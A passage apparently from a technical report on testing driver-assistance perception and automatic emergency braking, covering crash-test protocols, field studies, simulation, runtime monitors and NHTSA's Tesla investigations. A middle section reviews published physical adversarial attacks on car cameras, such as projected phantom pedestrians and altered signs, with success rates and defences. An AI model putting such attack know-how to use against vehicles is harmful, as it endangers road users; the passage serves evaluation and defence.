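The laboratory then checks randomly chosen cells, three to five in each scenario's standard range and two in an extended range with less common speeds or impact points. If a car's result differs from the prediction by more than 2 km/h, the manufacturer can pay for two more runs, and the car has to pass both.

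Random checks discourage false claims, but three are too few to show that a manufacturer's predictions are reliable. If the predictions are wrong in one cell in five, three checks will find no errors about half the time.

About a tenth of the points are for robustness, meaning performance when the scenario differs from the standard one. On the track, the laboratory may change the target's speed or heading, or have a human steer naturally and look at a phone. It does not routinely test changes that mainly affect perception, such as unusual clothing, rain or a low sun. For those, the manufacturer has to submit data from real driving.

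The protocol covers unwarranted braking only briefly. Its head-on tests award points for strong braking, but if the car slows by more than 35 km/h from a speed of 40 km/h or more, the protocol also requires a dossier showing that the system is balanced to keep false interventions rare on the road. Euro NCAP may check this with harmless scenarios. The protocol sets no maximum rate of false interventions per kilometre.

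Manufacturers may also make AEB or the warning less sensitive when a camera detects that the driver is attentive. The laboratory then tests with a distracted driver or with the driver camera covered. Lowering the sensitivity is a sensible way to reduce needless interventions, but an attentive owner may get a later warning than the test result suggests.

### What independent testers found

The American motoring organisation AAA has tested AEB for more than a decade, and the systems have become much better at avoiding stationary cars. In AAA's 2022 tests, AEB prevented 17 of 20 collisions at 30 mph but only 6 of 20 at 40 mph. In the remaining collisions, it cut the impact speed by 86% and 62% respectively, to about 4 and 15 mph. Two years later, AAA's *Automatic Emergency Braking* reported that 2024 models avoided every collision at speeds up to 35 mph, while 2017 and 2018 models avoided 51%.

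AAA tested each car five times at each of 12, 25 and 35 mph. Fifteen runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 18% in that speed range, so the "100%" result applies only to the runs tested. The improvement over the older cars is still too large to be luck. The tests also used a soft replica of a car, and Euro NCAP found that some older systems fail to identify stationary trucks and trailers. IIHS added a motorcycle and a semitrailer to its own test in 2024 and now runs it at higher speeds.

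Intersections remain harder for AEB. All of AAA's 2022 intersection tests ended in a crash, and the cars gave no warning. Automotive Fleet's *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (2026) describes new tests, published in November, of four 2026 models with AEB designed for intersections. All four avoided a collision in the standard left-turn test, but three crashed when an oncoming car turned unexpectedly into their path.

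In Euro NCAP's left-turn tests, the car under test turns. The protocol has no scenario in which that car drives straight on and an oncoming car turns across its path, and FMVSS 127 has no intersection tests with other vehicles. Manufacturers may therefore have developed their systems for the scenario that earns points. The other scenario may also be harder, because the oncoming car gives little sign that it will turn until it does. Tests of four cars can't settle which explanation is right, but they do show that success when the car under test turns doesn't carry over to when the oncoming car turns.

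A pedestrian's clothing can matter as much as geometry. In tests that IIHS published in January 2025, three 2023 models drove at 25 mph toward an adult dummy crossing the road in the dark. The researchers varied the street lighting and the dummy's outfit, which sometimes included reflective material. A Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and a Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while a Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one. These totals cover all the outfits, so they don't isolate the effect of reflective material, but IIHS concluded that the high-visibility clothing road workers wear to be seen by drivers can cause some systems to fail.

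AAA (2025) ran a similar test on cars from model years 2024 and 2025, also at 25 mph, by day and by night. Its dummy wore ordinary clothes or an outfit that met the highest American standard for visibility. *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*, in AASHTO Journal, quotes Greg Brannon, AAA's head of automotive engineering research, who calls recent improvements promising but the performance with high-visibility clothing "mixed". Two testers with different cars therefore found the same weakness. A dataset labelled only for "pedestrian" and "night" would not have revealed it, because nobody could have split the results by clothing.

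### How many crashes AEB prevents

Only public roads show how AEB performs with real drivers, dirty windscreens and unplanned situations. The simplest study would compare the crash rates of cars with and without it, but the two groups also differ in their owners and in how far and where they drive. Researchers often deal with this by using crashes that AEB should not affect as a yardstick. If R is the number of crashes in which the car ran into the vehicle ahead and C is the number of yardstick crashes, then

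effectiveness = 1 − (R/C with AEB) / (R/C without AEB)

Suppose cars without AEB had 400 relevant crashes and 500 yardstick crashes, a ratio of 0.8. Cars with AEB had 120 and 300, a ratio of 0.4. The ratio is half as large, so the estimate is that AEB prevented half of the relevant crashes, even if one group drove much further than the other.

The method fails if AEB changes the number of comparison crashes. Abrupt braking by AEB could do this if the comparison is crashes in which the car is hit from behind, an attractive choice because they depend mostly on the other driver. If AEB caused 30 extra crashes of this kind, C would rise from 300 to 330 and the estimate from 50% to 55%, so AEB would look more effective because of the harm it did.

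Other biases are harder to remove. When AEB was an option, cautious buyers may have been more likely to pay for it, and it often came in a package with better headlights or other assistance. Comparing new cars with older ones avoids the bias from buyers choosing options, but adds differences in age, tyres and drivers. Police records also leave out many minor collisions, so a study that relies on them counts a serious crash as prevented if AEB reduces it to an unreported bump.

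PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data, estimated in January 2025 that AEB had reduced front-to-rear crashes by 46% in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023. It estimated that pedestrian AEB had reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by only 9%. IIHS had estimated in 2022 that pedestrian AEB lowered pedestrian crash rates by about a quarter, but found no measurable benefit on unlit roads at night. The two studies counted different crashes, which may explain part of the gap between their pedestrian AEB estimates.

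On this evidence, AEB prevents about half of crashes into vehicles ahead and a much smaller, less certain share of crashes with pedestrians. Both figures are well below the track results, but real crashes also happen at higher speeds, on wet roads and in manoeuvres that no protocol includes. The field figures also cover whole model years, so a manufacturer can't use them as evidence for its own new network. Because nearly all new cars now have AEB, future studies will have few unequipped cars of the same age to use and will mostly have to compare better systems with worse ones.

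### Unwarranted braking on the road

The best-known American investigation of unwarranted braking covered 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. NHTSA opened it in 2022 and closed it on 2 July 2026. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), there were 300 reports of unexpected deceleration when the investigation began. There were 45 reports in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before the investigation closed.

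NHTSA cited this decline and the low hazard seen in the incidents. The cars had stayed in their lanes, and the gap to the vehicle behind had not shrunk enough to cause a collision. Tesla had released software updates aimed at the problem in early 2022.

The updates probably helped, but complaints are a poor measure of how often cars brake without cause. If each of the 695,000 cars drove 15,000 kilometres a year and braked needlessly once per million kilometres, the fleet would have about 10,000 such events a year. The 19 reports from 2025 would fit that rate if one event in 550 led to a complaint. Complaints can also fall because owners get used to the behaviour or news coverage fades. The original complaints described braking while assistance such as adaptive cruise control was on, so they don't measure AEB alone.

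The closure therefore shows only that NHTSA found no sufficient hazard in the incidents reported to it. To show that the cars meet a particular rate, a manufacturer has to record every intervention in a sample of cars and have people review the recordings, as Li Auto did over 10 million kilometres.

Track results can't supply the missing evidence either. NHTSA announced that the 2026 Model Y was the first car to pass its four new driver-assistance tests, one of which covers pedestrian AEB. That is good evidence that the car brakes when needed, but almost none about unnecessary braking.

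Recordings from customers' cars can also improve the earlier tests. If AEB brakes for a shadow under a bridge, the team can label the images, add the drive to its replay collection and build variants in simulation. The team should keep some of these cases out of the training data, because otherwise the next image test will partly measure memorization.

### How far simulated scenes can replace real tests

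Euro NCAP lets manufacturers use simulation to predict their results in both the standard and the extended range. If a car passes only one of three random track checks, it keeps a third of the points if accepted simulations produced the predictions, but none if the predictions were unsupported claims. For head-on collisions, which are too dangerous to stage routinely, simulation can fully replace the laboratory's track test, although Euro NCAP reserves the right to check. Euro NCAP does not accept simulation as evidence that perception copes with unusual clothing, rain or glare.

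That distinction is sensible. Engineers can measure a car's brakes and tyres and model them well, so a simulator that has matched the car at 40 and 60 km/h is probably reliable at 50. A neural network's response to an image is much harder to predict. Reflective strips, for instance, send headlight beams back towards the car. A simulator that treats them as white cloth would produce the wrong image, and the system could still pass every run.

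To check a simulator, the team can repeat its track tests in simulation and compare the times at which the car detects the pedestrian and brakes with those measured on the track. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres in 0.1 seconds, so an error of that size is enough to turn a stop into a collision. The comparison should include tests that the car sometimes fails, because the simulator has to reproduce the scatter in the results as well as the average. AAA's cars stopped in 17 of 20 runs at 30 mph, whereas a simulator without random variation would give the same result 20 times.

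Generated scenes, in which a model adds a pedestrian to a recorded drive or turns day into night, need a further check because they can look convincing to people and still affect the network differently from real ones. The team can film real encounters, generate matching versions and compare the miss rates per encounter. If the network misses 10% of the real pedestrians and 4% of the generated ones, the generated scenes are too easy, and passing thousands of them would be weak evidence that the network detects real pedestrians reliably.

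Simulation is weakest at estimating how often a car will brake unnecessarily, because a virtual road contains only the shadows, signs and steel plates that a person or model put there. It is much better at finding faults, and Hodge and colleagues cite work in which even crude simulators exposed real bugs in a robot's navigation. Any simulated collision is worth investigating, even in a rough simulator, but teams can rely on a simulated pass only in conditions where they have checked the simulator against the real car.

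## Testing perception against deliberately altered scenes

Recorded drives and track tests show how well a perception function works in ordinary traffic, but not in scenes that someone has deliberately altered. Stickers on a stop sign, marks on the road or a projected picture of a pedestrian can make the camera's neural network miss a real object or detect one that isn't there.

A network learns which visual features tend to go with each kind of object, and these are not always the features people use. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that people recognise a stop sign mainly by its lettering, while networks rely more on shape and colour. Such differences explain why a driver can still read an altered sign that the network misses. A projected pedestrian can fool a network for a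 simpler reason, which is that the network has learned to find pedestrians in images but not to check whether they are solid.

Researchers call it a hiding attack when the system misses a real object and an appearing attack when it detects a false one.

### From a misread image to a changed vehicle action

An alteration can affect the system at three levels. The network may misread one image. The tracker may then lose a real object or accept a false one. The car may then act differently, for instance by braking or running a stop line.

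Most published success rates for attacks apply only to a network tested on its own. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates of up to 90%, but the attacks were tested on networks that classify pictures of signs, not on cars. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) covers attacks judged by their effect on the whole system, but it is based on only 21 papers.

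Work on the third level goes back to experiments with production systems. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues showed flat pictures of objects, which they call phantoms, to a Tesla Model X and a Mobileye 630, a driver-warning system. A projected pedestrian made the Tesla brake, and a stop sign that appeared briefly in a billboard advertisement made it stop in the middle of the road. The Mobileye issued false notifications.

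The researchers' website says the Tesla reacted to a sign shown for 125 milliseconds, but *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, which summarises an article in Wired, gives 420 milliseconds for the Tesla and 125 for the Mobileye. A driver could easily overlook a sign shown for either length of time.

Nassi and colleagues argue that phantoms work because nobody trained the networks to tell real objects from pictures, not because of a programming error that a patch could fix. They suspect that the Tesla followed a "better safe than sorry" policy and braked for what the camera detected even though its other sensors found nothing.

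Hiding a real sign turned out to be harder. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed stop signs altered by previously published methods and filmed them from a roadway at distances of 45 to 4 metres. They measured how often four detectors found the signs, then applied those rates to a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and brakes. The most effective alteration had a 71% success rate on single images, but the simulated car never ran the stop line in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

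The tracker kept track of the sign because the detectors usually detected it before the car had to brake. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to stop, and one detector still detected the altered sign in 90% of images taken from 15 to 20 metres away.

The 71% figure is also inflated because it averages nine distance bands, including five beyond 20 metres where the detector missed the unaltered sign too. The average for the four nearer bands was 35%. An attack success rate therefore means little without the miss rate for the same sign when unaltered.

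Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the car's braking and tracking, assuming the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. With the new attacks, the simulated car failed to stop at the line in about 70% of runs.

The finding that earlier attacks had no effect on the car applies only to stop signs. When a pedestrian wore an earlier published clothing pattern, the simulated car hit them in 47% of runs, and the redesign raised this to 82%. The paper gives no collision rate for ordinary clothing, so some of these collisions may have nothing to do with the pattern.

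The simulation may have understated the danger from the original attacks. It dropped detections at random within each distance band, but real misses tend to cluster, and clustered misses make a tracker more likely to lose the object.

### Commercial sign recognition

The broadest test of production cars is *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. They name the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson as candidates, but don't reveal which they tested. One car recognised only stop signs, two only speed limits, and one both.

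The researchers reproduced three older hiding attacks, RP2 (2018), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). All three had fooled research networks other than those used to develop them, and FTE's developers had also reported success on one unnamed car. For the new study, the researchers developed each attack on two surrogate networks and used five pairings of car and sign. They tested each of the 30 resulting combinations three times.

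Only two of the 30 combinations (6.7%) hid the sign, compared with an average success rate of 52% on unfamiliar networks in the original papers. These two worked in all three runs and hid stop signs from the car that recognised both kinds of sign.

| Attack | Success on unfamiliar networks, original paper | Successful combinations on cars | Average on six research networks, retested | The same, allowing for sign memory |
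|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The original figures in the second column are out of date for current cars. FTE had by far the best record on research networks but failed on every car.

The last column reflects the researchers' discovery that some cars are designed to keep a sign stored after it disappears. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign stored, whereas an ordinary tracker typically discards an object within about three seconds.

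Such memory makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. Suppose a sign is in view for m periods, each long enough for the car to memorise it, and an attack works in each period with probability f. If the periods are independent, then

P(hiding succeeds) = fᵐ

P(appearing succeeds) = 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

With f = 50% and m = 5, the hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and the appearing attack 97%. Accounting for memory can therefore change which attack ranks as stronger. SIB's hiding attack looked stronger than its appearing attack when each image was scored separately, but with memory included, hiding succeeded 12% of the time on unfamiliar networks and appearing 64%.

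Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason the attacks did so badly on cars, but their results support this only weakly. The one car without memory resisted every attack, and the one car they fooled remembered stop signs. Because the results were all-or-nothing, success in one period also seems closely tied to success in the next, which the formula doesn't allow for.

The test speed may have mattered more. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, which gave the cameras far longer to read each sign than they would have on a road. Suppose a sign is legible from 30 metres, the car needs one second to memorise it, and an attack works 80% of the time in each second. The attack would then hide the sign in 61% of passes at 30 mph but only 5% at 5 mph, according to the formula. The low success rate on cars may therefore not hold at normal speeds.

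The small number of runs is another limit, because three failures in three runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63% for that combination. The researchers also estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is closer to a maximum than a minimum, because it counts every car sold by five brands, and the researchers tested only one model each from four of them.

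The 6.7% is a share of combinations, not the chance that an attack will work on a given car. One of the two cars that recognised stop signs failed every time against two of the six altered signs, which is a serious problem for its manufacturer however well the other cars did.

### What the 2025 and 2026 papers add

Appearing attacks have since worked much better on production cars, as the memory formula predicts. Ma and colleagues tested false signs on two cars, with ten drives per scenario. In 97% of drives, the dashboard displayed a false 5 km/h speed limit or "children crossing" warning, but this doesn't show that either car slowed down.

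The effect on driving was tested only in simulation, where the new false stop sign stopped the car in all ten runs. Earlier designs never stopped the car, because it detected them too late to react.

Ma and colleagues also asked 121 people about the images. Only 21% took the false sign for a real one, and 41% thought the image was likely to appear in daily life. A driver could therefore fail to recognize a false sign as a sign, but somebody could still find it odd enough to report.

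*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a simulator to test attacks on three complete research driving programs rather than on single networks. Attacks meant to stop the car often worked on more than one program. Attacks on steering were harder because they also had to get past the software that turns a planned path into steering commands and the rules that compare the path with the GPS route.

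Newer programs often use one network to plan a path directly from the sensor data. In *Off the Rails* (2026), a printed pattern raised the share of simulated situations with an unsafe time to collision from 4.9% to 22.8% for one such planner. The pattern never made a car leave the road or drive the wrong way. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), patterns on a phone screen made a physical test vehicle turn left or right although it was programmed to go straight. The vehicle followed the whole attack sequence in both test environments.

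These results raise concerns about functions that steer continuously, but they don't show how a production car would behave in traffic. The physical tests often use small vehicles. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) tested camouflage on a 1:18 scale model, where it succeeded 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the type of network. Success rates were higher in simulation, which the paper attributes mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes.

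### How serious the road risk is

Those who consider these attacks a serious risk argue that some are easy to carry out. According to Nassi and colleagues, phantom attacks require no special expertise and a few hundred dollars of equipment, and an attacker can work remotely without leaving evidence at the scene. *bAdvertisement* (2022) extended the idea to printed advertisements, which could expose many passing cars to the same false sign.

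The opposing argument is that an attacker could more easily cover or steal a stop sign. A test with a small car in *RACF* (2026) supports this. The attack always worked when the pattern covered at least 90% of the sign, and covering the sign with a bin bag would presumably have worked too. *MobilBye* (2019) also called the complicated sign attacks of its time impractical, but it presented a simpler way to deceive the camera, using a drone. Simpler alternatives therefore make elaborate stickers less worrying, but they don't remove the threat from phantoms.

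Ordinary sabotage is also easier to notice. A missing stop sign endangers every driver, and somebody will probably report it. But a phantom that appears for a fraction of a second may affect only cars with a particular camera system, and the driver may not know why the car braked.

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, tested the other argument for a low risk, that an attentive driver will correct the car's mistakes. They ran OpenPilot, which steers and controls speed in more than 300 car models, in simulation. They gave the software errors as large as those earlier attacks had caused, rather than altering images. Every run ended in an accident when no driver or safety function intervened.

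| Error affects | Prevented by a driver who reacts in 2.5 s | Prevented by a driver who reacts in 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the car ahead | 40% | 53% |
| Steering | 48% | 78% |
| Both | 69% | 71% |

Even the fast driver failed to prevent about a quarter to half of the accidents, so the results don't support the claim that supervision makes such attacks harmless. The simulated driver follows fixed rules, and a real one might do better or worse. OpenPilot also had accidents in 12 of 120 runs without any attack, so the attacks may not account for every accident.

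A driver can do even less about a phantom that triggers AEB, since it causes the ghost braking that SMIRK's developers judged practically uncontrollable.

These papers report successful attacks of this kind only in experiments, and none documents a malicious one on a public road. That is weak evidence that none has happened, since a phantom leaves no trace and the driver may describe it as unexplained braking. Thieves do use CAN injection, because it lets them steal a car, but deceiving a camera offers most criminals no comparable reward.

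In driver assistance, hiding a traffic sign from the system seems a minor risk as long as the car only displays signs and the driver can still read them. Phantoms that cause braking deserve more attention because they may leave the driver no time to respond. So do patterns that hide a pedestrian, because they disable automatic emergency braking when the driver most needs it.

### Which defences have evidence behind them

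**Sensor fusion.** The best-supported defense is a second sensor that the attack doesn't affect. In Chen and colleagues' simulations of attacks that falsified the distance to the car ahead, automatic emergency braking (AEB) with its own sensor prevented every accident, while AEB that relied on the attacked camera prevented 19%. The 100% result is an upper limit because it assumes that the second sensor is always right.

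How a car combines its sensors determines which attacks it resists. If either of two sensors can trigger automatic emergency braking (AEB) alone, an attacker must deceive both to hide a pedestrian, but can cause needless braking by making just one detect an object that isn't there. If both sensors must agree, that false detection no longer triggers braking, but hiding a pedestrian from one sensor is enough to keep AEB from activating.

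Requiring the sensors to agree also makes the car miss more pedestrians when nobody is attacking. Suppose the camera misses 5% of pedestrians and the radar 10%, independently. The car misses 0.5% if either sensor can trigger braking and 14.5% if both must agree. A compromise is to brake gently when only one sensor reports a pedestrian and fully when both do.

Adding safety functions doesn't always prevent more accidents. When the errors affected both distance and steering, the simulated driver alone prevented 69% of accidents. Adding automatic emergency braking (AEB) and limits on the software's commands reduced this to 50–52%, because AEB took priority over the driver even when steering would have been better.

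Requiring several detections in a row filters out very brief phantoms, but how well this works depends on how many images the camera takes per second. A phantom shown for 125 milliseconds appears in one or two images at ten images a second, and in three or four at 30. A rule that requires three detections would therefore always reject it at the lower rate, but could accept it at the higher one. Requiring half a second of detections would protect better against phantoms, but would also delay braking for real pedestrians. A system that remembers detections for a long time, however, keeps a false sign in memory after a single brief detection.

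A car can check what it detects against a map, which can show, for example, that a motorway has no stop signs. Wong and colleagues found that GPS-based rules can override a network's steering when an attack has misdirected it, but they also cite earlier work in which such rules caused errors in ordinary driving. A car that relies too heavily on its map might ignore a genuine temporary sign at roadworks. Maps don't help against a projected pedestrian, because they don't record where people are.

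**Robust training.** Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, consider two approaches promising. Adversarial training has the same weakness here as for intrusion detectors: it may not help against new kinds of alteration. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image and uses the network's most common answer. It provides a mathematical guarantee that no change smaller than R can alter that answer:

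R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most common and second most common answers, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution. R measures the total change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels.

With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25, p_A = 99% and p_B = 1%, the guaranteed radius R is 0.58. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels that changes all three colours by 0.5 has a total change (L2 norm) of 27.7, almost 50 times R. The guarantee is valid, but it doesn't cover the kind of visible patch that somebody might put on a sign.

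To detect false objects, or phantoms, Nassi and colleagues trained four small networks to assess an object's light, context, surface and depth. Together, the networks identified 99.4% of phantoms without rejecting a real object. The absence of false rejections is stronger evidence if the test included many real objects.

Defences against printed patterns look weaker. With one defence that Ma and colleagues tested, their attack succeeded 44% of the time, but the network detected only 4% of genuine signs. Another preserved 97% of genuine detections, but the attack succeeded 83% of the time, so neither defence is ready for use in a car.

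### What an assessor can reasonably ask for

No developer can prove that a camera will resist every possible pattern, but an assessor can reasonably ask for a list of plausible alterations and tests of how the finished car responds to them. For the example car, the list should start with cheap methods: a projected pedestrian, a life-size printed picture, and a real dummy in clothing with a published pattern. Attacks on road signs matter only if the car acts on signs or the driver relies on the car's display of them.

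The developers should run these tests on a closed track, by day and in the dark, at the speeds at which AEB operates. Each test needs a matching run without the alteration. If the car hits a dummy in patterned clothing in 8 of 20 runs, that is evidence that the pattern contributed to the collisions only if the car hits the same dummy in plain clothing less often. The report should give results for all three levels, because they show where a failure began and whether the tracker or the second sensor stopped it.

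The assessor should also ask which sensors must agree before the car brakes, and what happens when one of them is wrong. The team can test this on a bench by feeding false objects into one sensor's output at a time. The test needs no adversarial pattern and covers future attacks that have the same effect, although it can't show how easily someone could cause that effect on the road.

Any defence that can reject a detection needs testing on real pedestrians, including partly hidden ones and people in unusual clothing. As with a blocking intrusion detector, about 300 encounters without a wrongly rejected pedestrian support a limit of 1% on the rate of wrongful rejections. The team should repeat the tests after each change to the network or the tracker, and add newly published attacks to the list in time for the yearly report under Regulation 155.

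Finally, the car should keep the images and radar data from every AEB intervention long enough for the manufacturer to investigate. Without them, when a driver reports unexplained braking, the manufacturer can't tell whether the car braked for a phantom, a shadow or a real pedestrian the driver hadn't seen.

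## Handling conditions the perception was not tested for

Perception can also fail when nobody has tampered with the scene, because the car meets something its developers did not train or test it on. Researchers call a difference between the development data and conditions on the road "distribution shift".

Fog, a low sun, darkness and dirt on the lens remove information from the image, so even an excellent network may be unable to find a pedestrian in it. A network may also miss an overturned lorry in a sharp image because its training images showed lorries upright and from behind. A car sold in another country encounters unfamiliar signs, road markings and vehicles. A new camera changes every image because its colours, resolution and mounting height are different.

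Shift can also raise the error rate when every image is of a familiar kind, if the car meets difficult conditions more often than it did in testing. Suppose a network misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 10% in the dark. If a tenth of the test encounters take place in the dark, the network's average miss rate in testing is 1.9%. For an owner who has half her encounters with pedestrians in the dark, the rate is 5.5%. Developers can predict the effect of this kind of shift if they split their test results by condition. To predict the effect of other kinds, they need to know what the car will encounter.

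### Known and unlisted conditions

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas, shown here with examples for pedestrian AEB:

| | Developers know the scenario | Nobody has listed it |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Area 1: a pedestrian crosses in clear daylight | Area 4: an odd roadside sculpture, which the car rightly ignores |
| Hazardous | Area 2: a pedestrian stands against a low sun | Area 3: an unforeseen combination of clothing, light and background hides a pedestrian |

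Developers reduce the known hazardous scenarios (area 2) by improving the function, restricting where it operates or adding a safe response. An unknown hazardous scenario (area 3) moves to area 2 once somebody finds it. For example, American testers showed that high-visibility clothing could defeat pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB), which some carmakers probably had not known.

If developers know that glare is a problem, they can build a detector that checks for it while the car is driving, and they can test that detector on glare. For conditions the developers haven't listed, the car has only general signs of trouble to rely on, and no test can establish what share of those conditions the signs would reveal.

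The American investigations described below all concern conditions the manufacturers knew about. Tesla had built a system to detect poor visibility, Ford had deliberately limited its cruise control's response to stationary vehicles, and comma.ai warned about stationary vehicles on its website. This doesn't show that unlisted conditions are less dangerous, because investigators look for repeated patterns and a single unusual crash rarely forms one.

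### How runtime monitors work

A runtime monitor calculates a score from the perception function's input or output and compares it with a threshold, usually over several images. If the score stays on the wrong side of the threshold, the car warns the driver, slows down or hands over control. There are four main ways to get the score.

Image-quality checks test whether the camera has a clear view by looking for areas at maximum brightness, low contrast, blur, or patches that stay the same while the car moves. Such a check might report glare when a fifth of the pixels covering the road ahead stay at maximum brightness for half a second. These checks need little computation, and engineers can explain their results. They can't recognise the overturned lorry, because the image of it is clear.

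Tesla had to improve how it detects blocked cameras for a feature that lets owners move their cars remotely through an app. NTD's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla’s Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk* describes two incidents in which snow covered the forward cameras and the cars clipped parked cars. Tesla released six software updates to improve this detection, and others to reduce the number of blockages it missed in wet and snowy weather. NHTSA closed the case because the incidents were few and minor, so the closure does not show how many blockages the new software detects.

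Uncertainty estimates use the network's own output. A network's confidence score is a poor guide, since it can be high for a wrong answer. A better method is to train several networks separately and measure how much they disagree. If network i gives a pedestrian the probability p_i, and p̄ is the average over N networks, the disagreement is

u = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − p̄)²

If four networks all output 0.5, their average is 0.5 and their disagreement, measured as variance, is zero. If two output 0.9 and two output 0.1, the average is the same but the variance is 0.16. Running four networks takes about four times the computation of running one, and because they are usually trained on the same images, they can all miss the same pedestrian. Many systems also estimate uncertainty only for objects they have detected, so a missed pedestrian gets no uncertainty score.

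Detectors of unfamiliar input compare a new image with the training data. SMIRK's monitor is of this type. One common version takes a list of numbers z from inside the network and calculates its distance from the average μ of the training images:

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here Σ describes how those numbers vary together in the training data. An image gets a high score if it differs from the average in ways that training images rarely do. This is the only one of the four methods aimed directly at unlisted conditions, but it measures how unfamiliar an image is rather than how dangerous the scene is, so a brightly painted house may score higher than a pedestrian in shadow.

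In the fourth method, the software matches the radar's objects with the camera's and raises an alarm if one sensor repeatedly reports an obstacle that the other doesn't. It can also compare a sensor's current output with its recent output. A car ahead should not vanish from the camera's object list unless it has changed lanes, turned onto another road or passed out of view. This check can reveal a vehicle that the camera has lost track of, but not one that it never detected.

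### Warning early enough

A monitor can detect a problem correctly and still be useless to the driver. Suppose a car is travelling at 120 km/h (33.3 metres per second) and controlling its own steering and speed. The driver is looking at the navigation screen when visibility worsens.

| Step | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor confirms the problem and warns | 1 s | 33 m |
| The driver looks up, understands and starts to brake | 2.5 s | 83 m |
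| The car stops, braking at 9 m/s² | 3.7 s | 62 m |
| Total | 7.2 s | 178 m |

If fog limits visibility to 100 metres and the monitor reacts only when a stopped vehicle comes into view, the car hits that vehicle without slowing down, because it would travel 117 metres before the driver braked. A driver who was already watching the road and reacted within a second could stop in 95 metres on a dry road, just short of the vehicle.

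The monitor therefore has to react to the fog before any obstacle is visible. It could also slow the car to about 77 km/h, a speed from which the same inattentive driver could stop within the 100 metres. But many stretches of fog contain no stopped vehicle, and a car that slows sharply for every stretch creates a hazard for the traffic behind.

As with intrusion detectors, false warnings can far outnumber real ones because dangerous conditions are rare. If visibility becomes dangerous once in 100 hours of driving and the monitor raises one false warning an hour, the driver gets at least 100 false warnings for every useful one and will probably learn to ignore all of them. Waiting two more seconds for confirmation would remove some false warnings, but the car would travel another 67 metres before the driver was warned of a real danger.

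A sensible compromise is to match the response to the strength of the evidence. The car can increase its following distance at the first sign of poor visibility, which does little harm if the sign was wrong, and sound the loud alarm only when the evidence is strong or the driver is looking away. The car then needs a reliable way to tell where the driver is looking, which production cars have not always had.

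### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

The most detailed public case about a runtime monitor concerns Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Despite its name, FSD is a level 2 system that the driver must supervise. It perceives the road using only cameras.

On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system, covering about 2.4 million cars. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024) lists four crashes that occurred after cars using FSD entered areas with sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

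That crash happened in Arizona on 28 November 2023. According to IT之家's *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026), a report on Tesla's later settlement with the victim's family, a 71-year-old woman had left her car to help direct traffic after an earlier accident in the glare. A Model Y using FSD hit her at high speed. The earlier accident suggests that the sun was making it hard for both people and cameras to see.

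On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes as a required step before the agency can seek a recall. The case now covered 3,203,754 cars and nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. NHTSA had also narrowed its focus from whether the system reacted appropriately to poor visibility, the question in 2024, to whether FSD's "degradation detection system", its monitor for impaired cameras, detected the problem and warned the driver.

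NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) says that in the crashes it reviewed, the monitor failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings with the same kinds of failure. In each of these, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

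Tesla began to develop an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, one day after it submitted the mandatory report on the fatal crash. Its own analysis found that the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and its concerns cover both the original and the updated monitor. It also planned to examine six more recent incidents.

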